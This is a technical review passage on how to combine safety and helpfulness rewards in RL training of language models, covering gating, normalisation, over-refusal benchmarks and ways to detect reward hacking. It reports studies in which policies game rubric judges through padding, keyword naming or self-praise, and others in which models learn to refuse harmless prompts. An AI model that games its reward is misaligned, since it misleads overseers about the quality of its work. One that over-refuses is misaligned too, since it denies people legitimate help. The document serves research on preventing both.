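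Partial credit is therefore safest when it measures progress on the gated requirement. Where no such measure exists, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* offers two options for groups in which every output fails. One adds a stored correct answer to the group. The other replaces the group's average with a fixed baseline of 0.1, so every failure gets a slightly negative advantage. If the outputs are independent, the average effect is the same as adding a term to the training objective equal to 0.1 times the chance that at least one output in the group passes. But each update only discourages the failures that the policy sampled, which is slow when there are many ways to fail.

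### Tightening the rule during training

A developer could also start with a loose threshold and raise it as the policy improves. If 30% of outputs at the start of training pass the loose threshold and 5% pass the final one, using the loose threshold reduces the share of groups of eight with no passing output from 66% to 6%.

There is little direct evidence for starting with a loose threshold and tightening it during training. The closest example, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026), gradually increases the weight of one reward but does not change its threshold. For a safety gate, a loose initial threshold also reinforces outputs that the final rule would reject, and the policy then has to unlearn them. Postponing difficult prompts gives a similar benefit without lowering the threshold.

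### What adding the rewards first throws away

GRPO needs one reward per output, so developers usually sum several rewards before computing advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) points out that this hides differences between outputs.

Suppose a group has two outputs and two pass-or-fail requirements. One output meets neither, so its total is 0. If the other meets one requirement, the totals are (0, 1), and if it meets both, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. (The paper uses the sample standard deviation, which makes these values slightly smaller than the formula used above.)

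Like MO-GRPO, the method from the translation experiment, GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A = w₁ · (r₁ − average₁)/(standard deviation₁) + … + w_k · (r_k − average_k)/(standard deviation_k)

The advantages are now ±0.71 when the better output meets one requirement and ±1.41 when it meets both. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

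Another of the paper's examples is wrong. Three outputs score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1, and the paper claims that GDPO would still produce non-zero advantages. But each output's second score is 1 minus its first, so its two normalised values have equal size and opposite signs, and they sum to zero when the weights are equal.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, give a general proof for rewards that can take any value. Hold all the other outputs in a group fixed and vary only the scores of output 1, whose weighted sum is

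s₁ = w₁r₁₁ + … + w_k r₁ₖ

GRPO computes advantages from the weighted sums alone. If the other outputs' scores are fixed, the group's average and standard deviation depend on output 1 only through its sum s₁, so its advantage is a function f(s₁). Any two sets of scores for output 1 with the same weighted sum therefore get the same advantage. Under separate normalisation, the average and standard deviation for each reward depend only on the scores for that reward. The advantage is then w₁f₁(r₁₁) + … + w_k f_k(r₁ₖ), which generally differs between sets of scores with the same weighted sum.

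The proof shows that separate normalisation makes more distinctions between outputs, but not that the extra distinctions are useful. If the weights accurately reflect what the developer wants, two outputs with equal weighted sums are equally good and should get equal advantages.

A calculation using two of the outputs from the paper's illustration suggests where the practical benefit comes from. They score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), so their totals are 1.05 and 1.00. Add a third output that scores either (0.5, 0.5) or (0.8, 0.2):

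| Third output | Total | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.06 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.00 | −0.71 | −0.003 |

Separate normalisation scores the balanced and lopsided outputs almost the same, with a slight preference for the lopsided one. The larger change is that it penalises both much less than normalising the total does. A gain on one reward comes with a loss on the other, so the totals are all nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns a gap of 0.05 into a large penalty. The individual rewards vary much more, so dividing by their standard deviations gives a smaller penalty.

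### Tests of separate normalisation

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, maths and programming. For maths, they rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. For programming, they also rewarded code that ran without errors.

| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
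| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME maths, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Programs with errors | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

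The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. GDPO usually did better. On AIME, the length reward lowered accuracy with both methods, and GDPO only made the loss smaller, so neither method matched the untrained models. On easier maths tests, the 7-billion-parameter model did about equally well with both.

Ye and colleagues found a much larger difference in their captioning experiments. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for accurate claims, for covering the content of a reference caption and for good writing. Normalising these rewards separately raised the model's score on DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0, while adding them before normalising lowered it to 38.0.

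Omitting the division by the standard deviation solved the problem in Wang's experiment but failed in the tool-use experiment, where accuracy was 29.3% and none of the outputs had the correct format. The division may explain both results. In the tool-use experiment, correctness scores ran from −3 to 3 and format scores from 0 to 1, so groups whose outputs differed only in format had small spreads. Dividing by those spreads strengthened the format signal. In Wang's experiment, the division strengthened a reward that the agents were better off ignoring.

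### Rewards that count only after another is met

Liu and colleagues first tried to prioritize accuracy by reducing the weight on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points, because short answers were still much easier to produce than correct ones.

They then made the length reward conditional on a correct answer, like the brevity bonus in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In general, a conditioned reward is

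r_k if r_l ≥ t, otherwise 0

where r_l is the reward with priority and t is its threshold. A wrong answer here gets the lowest possible score on both rewards, so no choice of positive weights can place it above a correct one.

With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME under GDPO, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its answers were over the limit. Under GRPO it scored 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were over the limit. Changing the weight also had a more predictable effect once the reward was conditional.

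Ye and colleagues used a gate in a similar way. The reward for good writing counted only if a caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. They compared this with a penalty that grew in proportion to the departure from an acceptable length:

| Length rule | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 71.6 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Graded penalty | 52.7 | 72.7 | −33.0 | 90 |
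| Gate | 52.0 | 75.3 | −19.0 | 203 |

The gate did better than the graded version on CaptionQA, which measures how useful a caption is for answering questions about the image, and on CapArena, which compares captions head to head. It did slightly worse on DCScore. The gate also let the policy try any length within the limits, whereas the policy trained with the graded version seems to have settled on short captions. Both limits mattered. Without a lower limit, the policy wrote captions averaging 80 words, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

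### Apply the gate before normalising

In both experiments, the gate changed a reward before normalisation. Treating the gate as one more reward to normalise can undo it.

Suppose a group contains four copies of answer A (full detail, helpfulness 0.95) and four of answer C (refusal with help, 0.30), and the safety gate is at 0.5. Applying the gate to helpfulness gives A a reward of 0 and C a reward of 0.30. Their advantages are −1 and 1, so training makes the policy less likely to produce A.

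If the developer instead treats helpfulness and passing the gate as separate rewards and normalises each one, A gets 1 for helpfulness and −1 for failing the gate, while C gets the reverse. With equal weights, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about safety from this group. Replacing the failing score with a penalty of −100 changes nothing, because normalisation scales it back to −1. If the developer had added that penalty to helpfulness before normalising, A would still have an advantage of −1.

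*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to help caregivers, similarly objects that GDPO treats safety as just one of five normalised rewards. *What Broke & Why* reports four failed attempts with GDPO or its variants. In the plain version, four other rewards diluted correctness. Another run became unstable, a third ran out of memory around step 213 without learning anything, and a fourth showed no learning after about 250 steps. None beat a single reward gated on correctness. The runs differed in several ways and at least one had a technical fault, so they are weak evidence against GDPO in general. They fit the calculation above, though, and in Wang's experiment separate normalisation prevented the collapse but left the agent at 31.2%, below the 49.5% it reached without the extra reward.

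The opposite argument applies to penalties that a developer intends as a trade-off. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) studies penalties whose multipliers, λ_k, adjust during training, as in Safe RLHF. It shows that adding the terms before normalizing them multiplies each λ_k by the standard deviation of its penalty divided by that of the total. The same effect let readability dominate the translation reward.

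If four outputs in a group of eight break one rule and only one output breaks another, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.33. The more common violation then gets 1.5 times the weight, even if the multipliers are equal. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, which changes the effective weight of everything else.

Normalising each penalty separately keeps the weights at λ_k. Girgis and colleagues found that this made training more stable in a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid lava and keep its battery charged. They acknowledge that the multipliers then apply to normalised penalties, so the policy no longer optimises the original objective. This change matters less when the multipliers adjust to meet a limit on violations, because the limit still applies to how often the policy breaks the rule.

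## Keeping the policy from refusing too much

Even a bare refusal passes nearly every safety test, so whether the policy learns to rely on refusing depends on the rewards for other answers. In the household chemicals example, a strict gate, noise near the threshold or a large graded penalty can each give a refusal the highest reward. A refusal also gets the highest reward without any gate or penalty if the developer scores only safety on risky prompts. The bounded answer (B) then receives 0.80 and both refusals receive 1.00, so useful detail can only lower the reward.

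### What a safety-only reward teaches

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test. Qwen3Guard is a model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its developers used it to train the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on harmful prompts, with a reward of 1 if both the reasoning and the answer were safe and 0 otherwise. They trained another version on a hybrid reward, which starts from a helpfulness score and caps it at −10 for unsafe text and at −5 for a refusal. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning:

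| Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The safety-only model got its perfect score by refusing almost everything. The report does not state which prompts the refusal rate covers. If it covers all 2,000 harmful and 210 benign test prompts, the model must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones. The hybrid model rarely refused, but the two judges disagree about how safe it was, probably because a partial answer is harder to judge than a refusal.

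Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone. The safety reward quickly levelled off and the model's answers got shorter. The model then refused harmless and ambiguous prompts too.

Including harmless prompts in safety training does not remove the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on a mix of harmless, grey-area and harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% but also lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, both in relative terms. A later training stage recovered most of the lost compliance but reversed about half of the gain in refusals.

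### Safe-completions

OpenAI's o3 and earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show that wording could change this decision. o3 gave full calculations when a user asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a firework composition from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information more bluntly.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of response:

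- a full answer, when the request is harmless
- a high-level answer without operational detail, when the policy restricts the topic
- a refusal with a reason and useful alternatives, when no part of the request is safe to answer

Reinforcement learning then applies the product rule. Because this rule uses a safety score graded by severity and gives credit for indirect help, a good refusal can earn a substantial reward.

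OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model refused prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a usable procedure. It still refuses users who state an intention to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. Automated graders scored their answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe as the refusal-trained version on the others.

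On a scale from 1 to 4, the helpfulness of safe answers rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious prompts. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from how refusals are scored. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively.

Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

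| Comparison | Training | Safety score | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 0.87 | 30% |
| | Safe-completion | 0.90 | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 0.85 | 32% |
| | Safe-completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 0.90 | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model much more helpful without making it less safe. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

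On 620 prompts about biological risk, the two models in the controlled pair were equally safe, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Among the released models, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a high or moderate risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But these models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the reward may explain only part of the difference.

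Even the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of grading. Besides changing the shape of the reward, safe-completion training changed the target from a correct refusal to a safe output, added credit for useful refusals, and supplied examples of partial answers. Any of these changes could explain why reviewers found the answers more helpful. Testing grading alone would require replacing the safety score with a pass or fail and keeping everything else the same.

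### Does grading itself reduce refusals?

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) come closer to that test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using a commercial safety judge that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the graded reward was 1 minus this probability. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On all other prompts, both versions rewarded the model for not refusing.

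The table shows the results of both runs of each version. HarmBench measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard contains 1,319 harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Reward | HarmBench, harmful compliance | OR-Bench-Hard, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Graded | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Pass or fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Graded, with a second judge for uncertain cases | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% |
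| Graded, plus helpfulness on other prompts | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% |

The graded reward improved safety, clearly in one run and slightly in the other, but did not clearly reduce over-refusal. Refusals averaged 21% with the graded reward and 17% with the pass-or-fail reward, but two runs with the same reward differed by more than these 4 percentage points.

False alarms from the second judge can encourage refusals. In a human-labelled sample, the judge flagged 58.1% of the harmless answers among the uncertain cases. Adding it raised refusals in both Llama runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, however, refusals rose from 47.8% to 74.3% in one run and fell from 76.9% to 17.7% in the other, so the effect is not reliable.

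In two runs, adding a helpfulness score on the harmless prompts improved Llama's general answers, which beat the original model's in 59% and 53% of comparisons, up from 23% and 34%. But in both runs Llama refused more often on OR-Bench-Hard than it did with the graded reward alone. A model can become more helpful overall and still refuse borderline requests, so over-refusal needs its own test.

### When a refusal and a severe violation earn the same

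The product rule separates answers poorly when their rewards are near zero. In the chemicals example, a fifth answer, E, could give complete instructions for hurting someone. If it scored 0.95 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, its reward would be 0, while the bare refusal (D) gets only 0.05. With β = 0.05 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy would write D just 2.7 times as often as E. If the safety model mistakenly gave E a score of 0.10, E's reward would be 0.095, higher than the refusal's.

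The design therefore depends on OpenAI's credit for useful refusals. The refusal that offers help (C) earns 0.30, and the optimal policy writes it about 400 times as often as E. If the policy rarely writes answers like C, or the helpfulness model undervalues them, the policy has little incentive to refuse under the product. In a GRPO group containing one each of C, D and E, the advantages are 1.40, −0.51 and −0.89, so training discourages both the bare refusal and the severe violation.

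A milder violation can earn much more than a bare refusal. Under the product rule, an answer with 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.30 for safety earns 0.285, almost as much as C. Yuan and colleagues found that, on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, and they suggest that the additional failures were probably less severe. The product rule could explain this pattern, but so could the other changes in training.

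One possible repair is to charge separately for violations:

r = h · s − c · (1 − s)

With c = 0.5, the five answers earn:

| Answer | Product | Product with charge |
|---|---|---|
| A: full detail | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| B: bounded answer | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| C: refusal with help | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E: severe violation | 0 | −0.50 |

B still ranks first, and the optimal policy now writes D about 60,000 times as often as E. But if c exceeds 1.3, C overtakes B, so c must be set as carefully as any other graded penalty. The hybrid reward for Qwen3 also keeps refusals above violations, since it caps refusals at −5 and violations at −10. But a refusal with useful alternatives usually earns no more than a bare one, because the cap of −5 applies to both.

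### Different rewards for different prompts

Another approach is to decide in advance which prompts are harmful and score the answers to each kind of prompt differently. TARS, which Kim and colleagues developed after their model collapsed into refusals, does this. On harmful prompts, an answer gets the full reward if its harmfulness score is below 0.1, and otherwise gets 1 minus that score. On harmless and ambiguous prompts, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task.

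Kim and colleagues trained models on prompt sets that were 10% to 90% harmful. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also more likely to refuse, so the mix of prompts acts like a weight on safety. Adding ambiguous prompts from OR-Bench reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Applying the general reward model to harmful prompts as well produced a similar trade-off over a narrower range, so splitting the reward mainly gave them more control over the balance between safety and refusals.

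The weakness of this approach is that neither label suits a request that deserves a partial answer. Here are the rewards for the chemicals question under each label:

| Label on the prompt | A: full detail | B: bounded answer | C: refusal with help | D: bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, score safety | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmless, score helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

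B never wins, so the policy learns to refuse if the developer calls the prompt harmful and to give full detail if the developer calls it harmless. The product rule avoids this because it scores both qualities on every answer.

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses an even sharper division. A program checks whether an answer contains a standard refusal phrase. Refusing a harmful prompt is rewarded, and refusing a benign one is penalized by the same amount. Among the answers to a benign prompt that don't refuse, those with above-average helpfulness also get a bonus, which refusals can't receive.

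The next table compares this with ordinary refusal training. The attack figures come from WildGuardTest, which includes disguised harmful requests. The refusal figures come from the harmless prompts in CoCoNot, which tests whether models decline the right requests.

| Model | Measure | Before | Refusal training | AlphaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Successful attacks | 31.6% | 18.5% | 6.4% |
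| | Harmless prompts refused | 11.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Successful attacks | 14.0% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 11.1% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Successful attacks | 27.1% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless prompts refused | 3.7% | 12.7% | 6.9% |

The two smaller models became safer and refused fewer harmless prompts. The largest also became safer, but it refused nearly twice as many harmless prompts as before. In a separate run without the helpfulness bonus, refusals of harmless prompts still fell during training, so the penalty seems mainly responsible for preventing them. The bonus mainly preserved general ability.

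On harmful prompts, AlphaAlign rewards a safe partial answer no more than a violation, because neither contains a refusal phrase. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) makes this division less strict by scoring sensitive prompts separately. On these prompts, a safe refusal earns 0.5 points for safety, and an answer that complies earns 1.0 for complying.

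The size of the over-refusal penalty also matters. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies models that also process images, reports that when the weights on safety and over-refusal were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The researchers then gave safety far more weight.

A strict rule can also reduce refusals if over-refusal counts as a failure. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models together, one to answer and one to suggest corrections. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was safe and did not refuse a request that deserved help, and 0 otherwise. Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and refusals on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. The second model also corrects answers after training, so the improvement is not due to the reward alone,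 but the result shows that a pass-or-fail reward need not make a model refuse more.

### Competing rewards for reasoning and answer

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) traces over-refusal to the way models reason before they answer. Kim and Kumar found that several open models rarely considered harmful interpretations of a request. When the reasoning did turn harmful, the answer usually became less safe too. They argue that a model needs to explore the harmful interpretation of an ambiguous prompt and still be able to return to a safe answer.

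On harmful prompts, their method therefore rewards harmful reasoning, up to a limit of 0.3, and a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness.

Kim and Kumar first added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output. Answer safety soon reached its maximum, so the model then learned mostly from the reward for harmful reasoning. Its reasoning kept getting more harmful, which made its answers to harmless prompts less helpful. Skipping outputs whose answers were already fully safe made the reasoning less harmful than intended.

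The version that worked computes separate GRPO advantages for the reasoning and the answer, and applies each only to its own part of the text. Kim and Kumar tested the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, on harmful requests under two kinds of attack and on three sets of harmless prompts. They combined the rate of resisting attacks, a, and the rate of complying with harmless prompts, b, into √((a² + b²)/2):

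| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, separate advantages | 0.930 |
| Both rewards added together | 0.910 |
| Reward on the answer only | 0.892 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |

The differences are small, and this formula measures balance poorly. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than a model that scored 0.70 on both parts. An ordinary average would give the first model 0.50, and a geometric mean would give it 0. Kim and Kumar also merged four training runs into one model for each method they trained, so the scores don't show how much the runs varied.

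There is better evidence that the model learned to return to a safe answer. When Kim and Kumar inserted harmful reasoning at the start of its response, its answers to one set of dangerous requests scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for a model trained on the answer reward alone. The method has a drawback if users can read the reasoning, because training encourages the model to put harmful material there.

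### Measuring refusals and safety together

A model's score on a safety test means little without its score on an over-refusal test, and vice versa, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything or on the second by answering everything. The harmful and harmless prompts also need to be similar enough that a model cannot tell them apart by topic alone.

XSTest, the first dedicated test of over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench has 80,000, which language models produced by writing harmful prompts, rewriting them as harmless ones that still look harmful, and filtering the results. These tests are becoming less useful for comparing the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal sets are close to saturated for six recent models. XSTest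 is also so small that if a model refuses 20 prompts, or 8%, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 12%.

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 47 sets of three matched prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe nearly the same task but have different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. Refusal rates for the 19 models tested in May 2026 ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

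To measure whether a model refuses selectively, Weidener and colleagues calculate

J = refusal rate on the riskiest prompts − refusal rate on the benign prompts

This is the same J that measures the strength of a gate's signal, with refusals in place of rejections. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, so the drop came from refusing more benign ones.

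J counts every refusal of a risky prompt as correct, but even the riskiest prompts in the matched sets describe legitimate research, and a bounded answer may be the best response. Nine of 18 leading models often gave partial help on these prompts, which a simple count of refusals misses. Weidener and colleagues therefore sort responses into five levels, from full compliance to no usable response. They also use 15 separate prompts that any safe model should refuse. Three models refused these only 1.3% of the time, so their low refusal rates elsewhere are weak evidence of good judgement.

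A test of a released product may also measure more than the policy. Weidener and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates of Anthropic's models to how they accessed the models rather than to the weights, since nearly all the refusals followed a few standard templates. *The Alignment Waltz* found that filters that block whole answers increased over-refusal. A developer comparing aggregation rules should therefore test the trained policy without any filter first, then the complete system.

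Repeating training runs matters as much as the choice of test. When Lee and colleagues used the open safety model WildGuard as the judge, two runs that differed only in random seed produced models that refused 59.1% and 19.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. With that much variation, one run per rule is not enough to tell which rule causes more refusals.

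## Checking the reward and the trained model for reward hacking

Developers can see over-refusal as soon as they test for it. Other forms of reward hacking can look like progress during training because the reward keeps rising. Developers need evidence other than the reward to find them, and some of the evidence that is easiest to collect is available before training starts.

### See what the reward pays for

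A developer can take answers from the untrained model, edit them to imitate likely shortcuts, and score both versions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the change in reward, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
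| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrases kept the meaning, so a score change of about one point means little. When the criteria were summed, an answer could drop its most important advice, add a medical term and score higher. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming the term. Adding a needless test clearly lowered the score only under ProRubric, whose failure clauses cover harms that the original criteria leave out.

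Deleting the key advice didn't lower the reward much under any rule, probably because the untrained model's answers already failed most of the groups and had little reward to lose. A developer should therefore run the test on good answers too.

The test also does not fully predict the effects of training. Naming raised the reward most in medicine, and medicine declined the most after training. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the reward in all four subjects, including by 18.9 points in writing, and writing improved after training.

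The same edits can test a proposed repair. The extra criterion for staying in scope, which raised appropriateness after training, responded mainly to padding. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence instead.

### Remove the required evidence

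A second test checks whether the judge credits a criterion only when the response contains what the criterion asks for. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) define "vacuous credit" as credit that a judge gives when the required information or action is entirely missing. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge marks this criterion as met when the model only says that guidelines differ between regions.

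Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything the criterion required. The other, a control, deleted generic statements and kept the required content. The training judges then scored the edited responses:

| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
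| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Even the better judge withdrew credit less than a third of the time. These figures are valid only if GPT-5.5 deleted all the relevant content, so a developer repeating the test should read a sample of the edits.

One wrong award can make GRPO reinforce an output it should discourage. Suppose four outputs earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 0.2 of the third output's reward is vacuous. Its reward is 0.05 above the average, so training reinforces it. Without the vacuous 0.2, it would earn 0.4, which is 0.1 below the new average, and training would discourage it. A vacuous award can change the reward more when its criterion controls a gate. If an output has earned 0.6 on other criteria, a vacuous award worth 0.2 raises a weighted sum from 0.6 to 0.8, but with a gate it raises the reward from 0 to 0.8.

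MetaRubric's remedy is to have the judge give three scores per criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. A small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, to check that it contains the required facts. Without the evidence checks but with the reader model, scores fell by 1.22 points on difficult health conversations and 2.59 on dental X-rays. Each configuration was trained only once, and all three scores come from the same judge, which could make the same mistake in each.

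A stronger judge makes fewer of these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weaker training judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as their stronger one, with nearly the same mix of causes. In 34.6% of cases the judge acted as if the answer had stated something it hadn't, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a broadly similar topic.

### Watch for scores that move apart

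Passing these tests does not guarantee a training run without reward hacking. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that in coding tasks, the initial rate of hacking did not determine when hacking became dominant, and that the timing varied even between repeated runs. The researchers fitted a simulator to a few smaller runs and used it to choose the order of training tasks. The best orders allowed 96.6% more training before hacking became dominant.

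*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to monitor a training run. Every 20 steps, two judges graded the same answers to prompts from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini was the judge used in training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much per token. On difficult medical prompts, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

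A gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may simply be stricter. The warning sign is one score falling while the other rises. A constant bias cannot cause this, but a bias that changes with the policy could. For example, if the second judge penalizes long answers, its score may fall as answers get longer even if their content improves.

The second judge should come from a different model family from the training judge's. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell after training on the weighted sum, by 8.2 points according to a judge related to the training judge and by 28.1 points on the same test according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

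Checks also need to be frequent because hacking can increase quickly once it starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, use of the shortcut then rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Hacking began sooner when the shortcut already tended to accompany good answers, so any surface feature that goes with high scores early in training is worth tracking.

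Mahmoud and colleagues also measure what the policy has just learned. At each check, they take the criteria that the training judge has begun to credit since the previous check and calculate the weighted share that three stronger judges all reject. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

They also propose a check that needs no other judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much the policy's average log probability per token for those answers changes when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. This check can't detect a bad rubric, though. With the stronger training judge, the difference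 kept shrinking to the end, even as judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model.

### What the warning signs mean

Several other signs cost almost nothing to record, but their meaning depends on the aggregation rule:

| Sign | Under a hard rule | Under a graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| One score rises while another falls | The falling score has no gate, or still clears its threshold | Compensation, or a penalty that is too small |
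| Many outputs score close to the threshold | Noise in the judge decides many rewards | The policy has stopped improving where the penalty ends |
| Many groups have identical rewards | All outputs fail, or all pass | Scores have reached a limit, or outputs have become near copies |
| Answers get much longer | The judge passes padded answers | Extra material keeps earning credit |
| Answers get much shorter | Refusals or evasions pass the gate | A penalty outweighs the value of useful content |
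| A second judge's score falls as reward rises | The policy has found false passes | The policy is exploiting scoring errors or cheap criteria |

To use the second sign, a developer needs an estimate of the judge's noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the gate's threshold is 0.6, the developer counts the outputs that score between 0.5 and 0.7. An output whose true score is one standard deviation from the threshold gets the wrong verdict 16% of the time, and outputs closer to the threshold get it more often.

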